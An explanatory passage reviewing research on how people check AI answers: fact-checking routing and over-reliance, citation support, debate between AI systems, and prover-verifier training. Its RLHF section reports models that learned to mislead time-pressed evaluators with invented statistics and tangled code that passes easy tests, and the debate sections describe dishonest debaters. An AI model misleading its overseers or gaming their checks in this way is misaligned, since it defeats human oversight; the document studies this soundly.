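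Other websites usually haven't copied a model's wrong answer. But if the mistake came from the web, searching with the model's wording may turn up pages that make the same mistake, as could happen with the question about opened ampoules in Humanity's Last Exam. Better sources would help in that case, but not when someone looks up the wrong words in an accurate Lojban dictionary.

### What might differ with current models

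Recchia and colleagues used models from 2023 or earlier and chose questions on which those models were right three times out of four. Current models would probably do better on the same questions, which would make it harder for people to improve on the models' answers.

The two-choice format probably made checking easier than usual, since someone who asks a chatbot a question normally gets one answer and no alternative to compare it with. But a person checking an answer today can ask another AI system, which participants in the experiment were not allowed to do.

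The group who researched alone was also too small to show whether seeing GPT-4's answer helped or harmed people on average. With ten people and such varied scores, a 95% confidence interval for the group's average score runs from about 64% to 82%.

In a more recent experiment, people could choose whether to check a chatbot's answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and the researchers had made three of the six wrong. Participants could visit any other source, and a browser extension recorded where they went.

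Some people checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked depended more on their existing attitudes to chatbots, such as how much they trusted them, than on the answer itself. People also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm, friendly style. This suggests that better search tools would have limited benefit, because people who already trust a chatbot may never use them.

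In a study by Yazan and colleagues, participants who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. The researchers did not assign people to either source, so those who asked a second AI may have differed in other ways. The comparison also favoured the second AI, because the researchers had set up the first to be wrong half the time. A second AI would be less useful for checking a model that is usually right, especially if both tend to make the same mistakes.

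## Fact-checking with an AI that searches

At Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues compared their AI fact-checker with people doing the same job. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then known as Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence might say that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct.

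### How the checker works

The researchers made the checker by training Gemini 1.5 Pro on fact-checks that people had written out step by step. Given a sentence, it does the following:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It copies out the most relevant quotations, with links.
4. It explains whether the evidence supports each claim.
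5. It gives a verdict on each claim, and calls the sentence accurate only if every claim is.

The researchers ran this process 50 times per sentence. They discarded runs that broke the format rules, for example by quoting words that did not appear in the search results, which left about 33 on average. The final verdict was the one that most of these runs reached, and the checker's confidence was the share that reached it. If 24 of 33 runs ended in "accurate", the verdict was "accurate" with 73% confidence.

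The researchers screened the 475 human raters, all online workers, for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. The raters could search the web but did not see the checker's output. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. The majority verdict on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time (84.7% according to the paper's appendix), still below the checker's 87.7%.

Labels from trained fact-checkers can also be wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used an automated screen on 1,749 items from fact-checking benchmarks and flagged 344 as possibly ambiguous or mislabelled. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of their own labels by hand and found them very accurate.

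### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

Jain and colleagues accepted the checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the raters' majority verdict on the other 280 sentences. The majority verdict was right on 71.3% of those, compared with 60.5% for the checker. That is about 30 more correct verdicts, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

Routing works because people's accuracy fell by only 9 points on these sentences, while the checker's fell by 27. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. But the exact threshold was not critical, since a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the checker alone.

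Routing cannot fix the checker's confident mistakes. The published percentages work out to about 236 mistakes by the checker, about 125 of them on sentences that never reached a person. Even if people had judged all 280 of their sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been about 93.5%.

### What to show the person checking

In a second wave of experiments, the researchers showed raters different parts of the checker's output for the sentences it was unsure about. Ten separate groups of about 72 people took part. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups.

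| What raters saw | Checker right | Checker wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row.)

Search results and quoted evidence helped people when the AI checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdicts helped even more when it was right, but made people rely on it far too much. Neither search results without selected quotations (68.7%) nor two fact-checks arguing for opposite verdicts (64.9%) made much difference.

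The researchers' sample fact-check, about strawberries and vitamin C, suggests why quotations might help even when a verdict is wrong. The checker concludes with 95% confidence that strawberries supply a significant share of an adult's daily vitamin C, on the grounds that adults need 40 mg a day and 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg. But one of its own quotations gives a range of 5 to 50 mg per 100 g, and at the bottom of that range, 100 g would supply only an eighth of the daily need. The verdict may well be right, but a person who reads the quotations can see a complication that the checker's reasoning omits.

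The best form of assistance also depends on how often the checker is right. If people behaved the same way on easier sentences, the figures in the table imply that showing the verdict would give higher accuracy than showing evidence alone once the checker was right more than about 74% of the time. People would still over-rely on the checker just as much, but they would be misled less often because it would make fewer errors. So the display that does best in a test on ordinary answers could do badly on the difficult cases people are there to catch.

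The researchers offered some raters a bonus that doubled their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

Measuring the effect on majority verdicts required more ratings per sentence, so the researchers reran the evidence experiment and invited all previous participants. The majority was now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. But many of these raters probably had more practice than the unaided raters behind the 89.3% figure, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the evidence.

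### After the raters had practised

A third wave used the same pool of raters, who by then had more fact-checking experience. Individuals working unaided scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. On the 280 difficult sentences they scored 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the second wave, so the improvement over time was about as large as the earlier benefit from evidence. Scores may also have risen because less accurate raters dropped out.

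| Who judged the low-confidence sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| The checker itself | 87.7% |
| First-wave raters, unaided | 89.3% |
| Returning raters with evidence | 91.3% |
| Third-wave raters, unaided | 90.3% |
| Third-wave raters with evidence | 90.5% |
| Third-wave raters with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores | 88.9% |

Within the third wave, evidence made no significant difference, which suggests that much of the earlier gain from 89.3% to 91.3% came from practice. Showing everything, including verdicts and confidence scores, cut individual accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The people had improved while the assistant had stayed the same, so its mistaken verdicts now misled people who would more often have been right without them.

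### Explanations that are convincing but wrong

Over-reliance had already appeared in a smaller experiment with an older model. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check, and half of them were true. Some participants saw only the claim, while others also saw ten Wikipedia passages or an explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written from those passages.

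| | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

People were almost as accurate overall with explanations as with passages, and explanations took less than half the time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. Readers of explanations also did worse overall than if they had always accepted ChatGPT's answer, which would have made them right 78% of the time. They rejected too few of its wrong explanations to make up for the right ones they rejected.

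Si and colleagues then showed people one explanation arguing that the claim was true and another arguing that it was false. This reduced over-reliance, but people were no more accurate than they were with the passages. One reason may be that ChatGPT can produce nonsense when it argues against a true claim. When asked to refute the claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, it wrote that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted the claim.

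People have the same difficulty beating a better AI system on many other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks scored in different ways. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone.

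The effect of combining people and AI depended on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. In one experiment, people classified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule it. Routing partly avoids this problem by giving people the cases where they are better.

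Most of those experiments predate current chatbots. An update by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds similar results for people and AI together, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of people alone or AI alone. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, with only small human audits.

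The 2024 review found that explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference, while the update found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Those gains are compatible with over-reliance, since an explanation that makes people follow a good AI more often will raise their average score. The update also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although that could reflect other differences between the experiments.

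### Checking a long answer one sentence at a time

Single factual sentences are unusually easy for non-experts to check, because one quotation can sometimes show whether the sentence is true, and the person does not have to judge whether the whole answer is sensible. Jain and colleagues chose sentences instead of full responses because reliable labels were easier to collect for sentences. But people usually need to know whether they can rely on the whole answer.

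Small error rates add up over a long answer. A checker that judged 87.7% of sentences correctly would get all eleven sentences of an answer right only about 24% of the time, if its mistakes were independent. Manual checking is expensive. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had professionals check AI answers to questions about misleading claims on Japanese social media. Each claim cost about $7.50 to check, and the answers contained 11.3 claims on average, so checking an answer cost roughly $85.

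Only a quarter of those claims answered the question directly. For example, if the question is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, the claim that ambulances there usually charge a fee is a direct answer, and a wrong one, while a statement about hospital fees would be supplementary. All six AI models that Niwa and colleagues tested were less accurate at checking direct answers than supplementary claims. Average accuracy over all claims therefore overstates how well a model checks direct answers, where errors matter most.

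Checking every sentence also cannot reveal what an answer leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested AI judges on flawed clinical notes and clean versions of them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight judging methods scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered information, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. A lay verifier who doesn't know that a fact belongs in an answer may be even less likely to notice that it is missing.

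An answer can also cite real sources and still give them the wrong weight. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note that a source may support a claim but be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Claims that combine several sources often have no citation to check. Their checker therefore reads the whole report for context and searches full documents beyond the report's citations. On claims from research reports, it was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE, an influential 2024 fact-checker from Wei, Yang and colleagues. SAFE, which inspired parts of the DeepMind checker's design, splits answers into claims and compares each with search results, an approach better suited to simple facts.

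Even specialists struggle to check AI reports. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among the real ones. The experts judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. About four in five of those claims were false, so rejecting every one would have scored about 80%. Huang and colleagues then had experts judge disagreements between the existing verdict and an AI checker's verdict, with a written case for each. Over four rounds with increasingly capable checkers, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. Experts may be much better at judging a well-documented objection than at finding the error themselves, but the better AI checkers also account for some of the rise.

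### Whether citations support the claims

A working link in an AI research report is weak evidence that the source supports the sentence beside it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested reports from 14 models. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and over 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model.

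When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources.

These figures may understate the models' accuracy. Another AI model did the judging, and the researchers manually reviewed only 50 to 100 of its decisions. Their method also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, though the citation may have been for only some of them. Accuracy was higher in other tests, including one cited in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), where it ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested.

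A claim can be true even when the cited page does not support it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems, in which several AI agents search, take notes and pass material to each other. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that assembled the final report introduced 84.7% of the errors. About 31% of that agent's errors were statements that its material did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as a missing source for a statement that did match the agent's notes. A reader who finds that a citation does not support a claim often has to search again to learn whether the claim is true.

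Human reviewers have also found sourcing problems. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed how four AI assistants answered questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers and major inaccuracies in 20%, according to an EBU press release (2025). In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), 327 of the 3,481 AI summaries that Google displayed for medical questions cited no sources, and uncited summaries were more common for longer, more complex and riskier questions.

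### Whether readers open the sources

Most people do not click on citations in everyday searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. People opened a cited source on about 1% of visits to results pages that included a Google AI summary. The researchers tracked only the first three sources in each summary, so the true rate may be slightly higher. Many searches also concern things that hardly need checking.

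Asking people to judge accuracy raises the click rate, but not by much. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess answers from nine chatbots. The highest click rate for any chatbot was about 12%, yet the students reported high satisfaction with most of the answers.

People read much more of the evidence when it is already on the page. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers assessed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, with two evidence documents available in the same window. Of these workers, 64% opened both documents for every claim, whereas only 10% to 28% of people clicked in earlier studies with links to outside pages. About 56% of the workers who also saw a written explanation opened everything, compared with 83% of those who saw none, so some of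 them probably relied on the explanation instead of the evidence.

In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. They used 73% of its correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, and the kind of explanation made no significant difference. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who had only ChatGPT's explanation accepted about 65% of its wrong verdicts. Some of the difference between the two experiments may come from the easier choice that Warren and colleagues offered, since a person can ask for more research without knowing the right answer.

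## Two AI systems arguing before a non-expert

A second AI system that argues against an answer could point a non-expert to a mistake they would not have found alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which one wins. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the honest side should usually win, and training a system to win debates should make it more honest.

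The judge does not need to understand the whole subject. Each debater attacks a weak point in the other's case, so the argument narrows until the judge only has to settle the last point the debaters disagree on.

### Narrowing a disagreement to one step

Irving and colleagues give counting prime numbers as one example. In a small version, a judge asks two systems, Alice and Bob, how many primes there are below 1,000. The answer is 168, but Alice claims 169.

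1. Alice has to split the total between the two halves of the range, and claims 95 primes below 500 and 74 from 500 to 999. The judge checks that these add up to 169.
2. Bob challenges the second half, which really contains 73.
3. Alice splits that half again, claiming 37 primes from 500 to 749 and 37 from 750 to 999. Bob challenges the second figure, which should be 36.
4. After about ten splits, only one number remains. Alice is left claiming that 961 is prime, and the judge finds that it equals 31 × 31.

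The judge has done some addition and checked one number, without counting any primes. Checking a count up to a billion would take only about 30 splits. If Alice had given the right total, Bob would have had no false figure to challenge.

Everyday questions rarely break down so easily into claims a judge can check. In another of the paper's examples, one debater recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can follow the argument but still has to know whether the service exists. Irving and colleagues also worried that people might keep believing a false statement they already accepted, whatever the honest debater said.

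### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

The first experiments with human judges found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues also used, and asked them to choose between two answers to a question. For some questions, the workers also saw quotations supporting each answer. For others, they saw the quotations and a written argument for each answer. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further.

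*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same team, tested whether the arguments had failed because neither side replied to the other. The team hired professional writers to add rebuttals and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges who read the arguments and rebuttals chose the right answer 72% of the time, against 75% for those who had only the story and quotations, but the difference was not statistically significant. Recchia and colleagues found no clear overall gain from one-off arguments for both sides, and Jain and colleagues found none from displaying opposing fact-checks.

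Later experiments hid the story from the judge completely. Debaters could quote from it, and software marked genuine quotations so the judge could trust them. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debating team, as both debaters and judges. They also tried GPT-4 as a debater. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used GPT-4-Turbo and had a model pick the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. Both teams compared debate with consultancy, where the judge hears only one side.

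| Debaters | Judges' accuracy after debate | Judges' accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |

Without any help, Khan and colleagues' judges scored 60%. Letting judges put questions to the debaters made no difference.

Debates between GPT-4 models may have brought no gain because GPT-4 debated badly. About a third of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also less convincing than a person when arguing alone for a wrong answer. Judges still chose the right answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 did this, compared with 60% when a person did.

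Hiding the story from the judges mattered because it gave the debaters something to reveal. One genuine quotation can tell a judge a lot about a story they have never seen, and each debater has a reason to quote what the other left out. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies, 52% of the judges' mistakes involved failing to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Marking which quotations are genuine mattered just as much, because without it a dishonest debater could invent a different story, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge.

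These experiments therefore show that opposing debaters can bring out evidence that a judge can trust. They are weaker evidence about questions where the judge already has the facts but the reasoning is hard. A judge with a browser is somewhere between having the facts and lacking them, because they can confirm a quotation from a public web page but might not know which page to look for.

### Debates about science and technology

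*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without a hidden text or marked quotations. The 507 participants were online workers without expertise in the ten topics, which included nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, one true and one false, and rated their confidence. Most then read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words per side, and chose again. Others questioned a single copy instructed to argue for one of the statements, whether or not it was true.

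In one debate, the true statement was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false statement was that it funded research into such flights and then concluded they were not viable. The honest debater cited Concorde. The debater defending the false statement replied that a government cannot ban something that doesn't exist.

| What participants did | Number | Right before | Right after |
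|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Questioned one AI system (consultancy) | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, with a majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant, but the final score was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. It was based on 53 right answers out of 92, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 68%.

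Of the 54 people who were wrong before the debate, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one. Because the group started below 50%, its score would have risen somewhat even if people had changed their minds at random, but the difference between these rates rules that out as the main explanation. Consultancy changed minds about equally in both directions, with 16 of the 39 people who were wrong switching to the right answer and 18 of the 41 who were right switching to the wrong one. Yet it raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debate.

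The starting score was low partly because of the study's design. Before showing the specific statements, the researchers asked a general question, such as whether supersonic aircraft had ever been developed. They wanted about half of the participants to hold the false general belief, so they randomly discarded some responses when too many people held the same belief. In the debate group, 45 of the 92 participants held the false belief. Debate raised their accuracy from 20% to 44%, which was still below half, and raised the other participants' accuracy from 62% to 70%. Most of the improvement therefore came from people who began with a false belief.

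The share of participants who held the false belief also affects the averages. If only a fifth of people held it and everyone responded as these participants did, accuracy would rise from about 53% to 65%, a smaller gain but a higher final score than in the actual sample. In the consultancy group, only 32 of the 80 held the false belief, which helps explain its higher starting score.

To test whether people had learned something general, the researchers asked 89 of them a different question on the same topic. For example, after reading about the ban on supersonic flights, a participant might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The group's accuracy was 58.4%, which was not significantly above chance. This is close to the 57.6% in the main debate group, so Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over. But the confidence interval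 for the difference runs from 13 points lower to 15 points higher on the related question, so the benefit could be mostly lost or fully preserved.

The researchers formed the voting groups afterwards from people in three of the experiments who had read the same debate but never met, so these results share participants with the first row of the table. About 59% of individuals in those experiments were right after the debate. If three such people made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 63% of the time, close to the observed 62.5%. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the number of correct groups from 45 to 47, too small a gain to show that weighting helps. With weighted votes, groups in which most members had started with the false general belief were right only 44% of the time, compared with 86% for the other groups. In a separate condition, people who discussed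 the debate with each other for three to ten minutes did not improve further.

The researchers told participants not to look anything up. A search for Concorde would have exposed the false premise in the example above, so people with a browser might do much better. Before seeing any debate, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 85% of the time and Google's Gemini 3 Flash 93%, so a participant who accepted either model's answer would probably have beaten the people who read debates. Debate is meant for cases where deferring to a model is unsafe because nobody knows whether it is right or honest.

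### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting example, Bob always knew which half of the range to challenge. With a much larger range, Bob might know from a separate calculation that the total was wrong but have no way to count the primes in each half. If Alice's error is in one place and Bob has to guess which half to challenge at each of ten splits, his chance of reaching it is about one in a thousand.

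Barnes and Christiano described this weakness in 2020 as the obfuscated-arguments problem. As *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarises it, the side defending a wrong answer can build a long, complicated argument to which the other side has no short rebuttal. Suppose the argument has 100 steps, each of which looks plausible. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is. The honest debater can object that at least one step must be wrong, but a dishonest debater could make the same objection to a sound argument of the same length, and the judge can't tell the two cases apart.

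Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true, so it can express doubt without locating the flaw. The prover then picks a claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. A prover that can't tell which of its own claims are false will struggle to pick out a bad estimate. The paper proves that an honest side can win with about as much computing power as its opponent.

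The proof requires the main conclusion to be stable, so that small errors in the estimates don't change it. A chain of 100 steps that all have to be true is not stable. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being true, the whole chain has a 37% chance, but at 99.9% per step it has a 90% chance. An estimator would need to tell 99% from 99.9% to know whether to believe the conclusion. Arguments with several independent lines of support are less sensitive to such errors, so the method suits them better.

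### How much the judge has to read

If the debaters can find each other's errors, the judge may need to read only a little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines "debate query complexity" as the smallest number of bits (0s and 1s) that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly.

Their main method resembles cross-examination. Alice writes out the result of every step in a computation, and Bob points to one step that doesn't follow. The judge reads which step Bob chose, then checks Alice's result for that step against its two inputs. For a computation with *m* steps, this takes at most

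log₂(*m*) + 3

bits. The logarithm is the length of the number that identifies Bob's step, and the 3 covers the result and its inputs. A million steps need about 23 bits, and a billion billion need about 63.

The paper gives a figure of around 20 bits for questions with a million bits of input, which is close to the minimum for an answer that depends on every one of those bits. The actual number grows with the length of the computation, but slowly enough to stay small.

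These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, which rules out obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with realistic limits as an open problem. Counting bits also leaves out how hard the last step is to judge. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate over a proof thousands of pages long that ended with the question of whether a particular "free functor" is unique. The question is short, but a judge still needs some mathematics to see whether the answer follows from the points both sides agree on.

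Experiments with AI judges also suggest that short debates can be enough. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model propose solutions to programming and logic problems and another criticise them, while a weaker model judged. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. Further rounds of rebuttal after the first criticism made no measurable difference. In the two combinations where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to repeat criticisms without checking them. A lay verifier who can't check a criticism may have the same problem.

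### Whether persuasive skill favours the true side

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. That skill could help a non-expert recognise the truth, but it could also make false answers more convincing.

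When unsure people hear from only one AI system, true answers seem to have little advantage over false ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models argued for either true or false answers, and people with low confidence in their own answers found both about equally persuasive. False arguments were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident in the correct answer. Few people were, since they gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong.

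The effect of persuasiveness on judges' accuracy may depend on whether the model has an opponent. When Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate in debates, where persuasiveness helped the correct side more, but less accurate in consultancy, where the model has no opponent and persuasiveness helped the wrong side more. Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern with human judges. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled human debaters raised accuracy by six points in debates and lowered it by six in consultancy, although neither change was statistically significant. In both studies, judges could rely on marked quotations, which limited how far a persuasive liar could mislead them.

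Models may also argue better for what they believe. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues recorded four models' views on 145 questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas. An AI judge then found the models more persuasive when they defended those views than when they argued against them. This would help a judge find the right answer when a model knows it but has to argue for a wrong one. But a mistaken model would have the same advantage when arguing for its mistake.

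## Judging programs and long texts against the clock

A model can become more persuasive without anyone intending it. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters are short of time, an answer that only looks right can score as well as one that is right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how much harder this kind of training made it to catch a model's mistakes.

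### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

In one task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers to questions from QuALITY, which the researchers had cut down to two options each. The freelancers saw the model's choice, its argument and the whole story, but had only three minutes, which was not enough to read the whole story. In the other task, ten students of computing or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem from APPS, a collection of coding puzzles. The students were all experienced in Python and could run the program on their own tests.

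In a pilot, the students wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs. APPS has about 34 tests per puzzle, and the researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed every one.

The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and dated from 2023. The researchers rewarded one reading model for arguments that people would probably judge correct, and another for answers that chatbot users would probably prefer. They rewarded the programming model for passing each puzzle's two easiest tests, which imitated the students' checks.

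| What the training rewarded | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: arguments people would judge correct | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading: answers chatbot users would prefer | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming: passing two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers. Nine of the ten students made more errors when judging the trained model's programs, even though the students spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests.

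An error rate of 58.5% on two-choice questions is worse than chance. This is partly because the scoring counted "not sure" as rejecting the model's answer, which made it an error whenever the model was right.

### What made the wrong answers convincing

Before training, the reading models often made obvious mistakes in their arguments. One model started by defending the first option and ended by defending the second. After training, the models' arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more relevant. In an argument about open-access publishing, the model made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

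The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate, named parts. It also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Students who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their tests, and incorrect programs often passed them.

One wrong program passed all four tests that a student wrote, and the student was certain it was correct. The program passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests, so it would have passed four chosen at random only about once in 200 tries. The student's tests were much easier than a random selection, and the training had rewarded easy tests.

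The researchers also trained models on whether their answers were really correct. Accuracy improved, and the false acceptance rate rose much less.

### Flaws in the training

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the experiment's training code cut off each story after 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), less than a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the questions were then impossible to answer. The model that scored the arguments received none of the story. The reading models therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though they could still learn to sound convincing.

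Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two reading set-ups with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy, which had not improved in the original set-up, rose from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the other reading set-up or repeat the human evaluations.

The programming experiment had milder problems. The software cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues reply there that many companies also train on shortened texts, and that real raters have no time to check long documents either.

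The dispute is about how often ordinary training produces models like these. It has less bearing on what the evaluators could verify, because they had the full stories and puzzles and still accepted many more of the trained models' mistakes.

Chandna and colleagues found that the starting model solved about 35% of the programming puzzles, so someone who rejected every program unread would have been wrong about 35% of the time. The students did slightly better than that before the training, with an error rate of 31.3%, and clearly worse after it, at 45.7%.

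### Training answers to be checkable

Developers can also train a model to make its answers easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The task is to find the father's age.

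In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), researchers first rewarded a model only for correct solutions. The model solved more problems, but its solutions became longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually made little sense to a reader. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from less heavily trained models.

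The alternative method repeats a cycle:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
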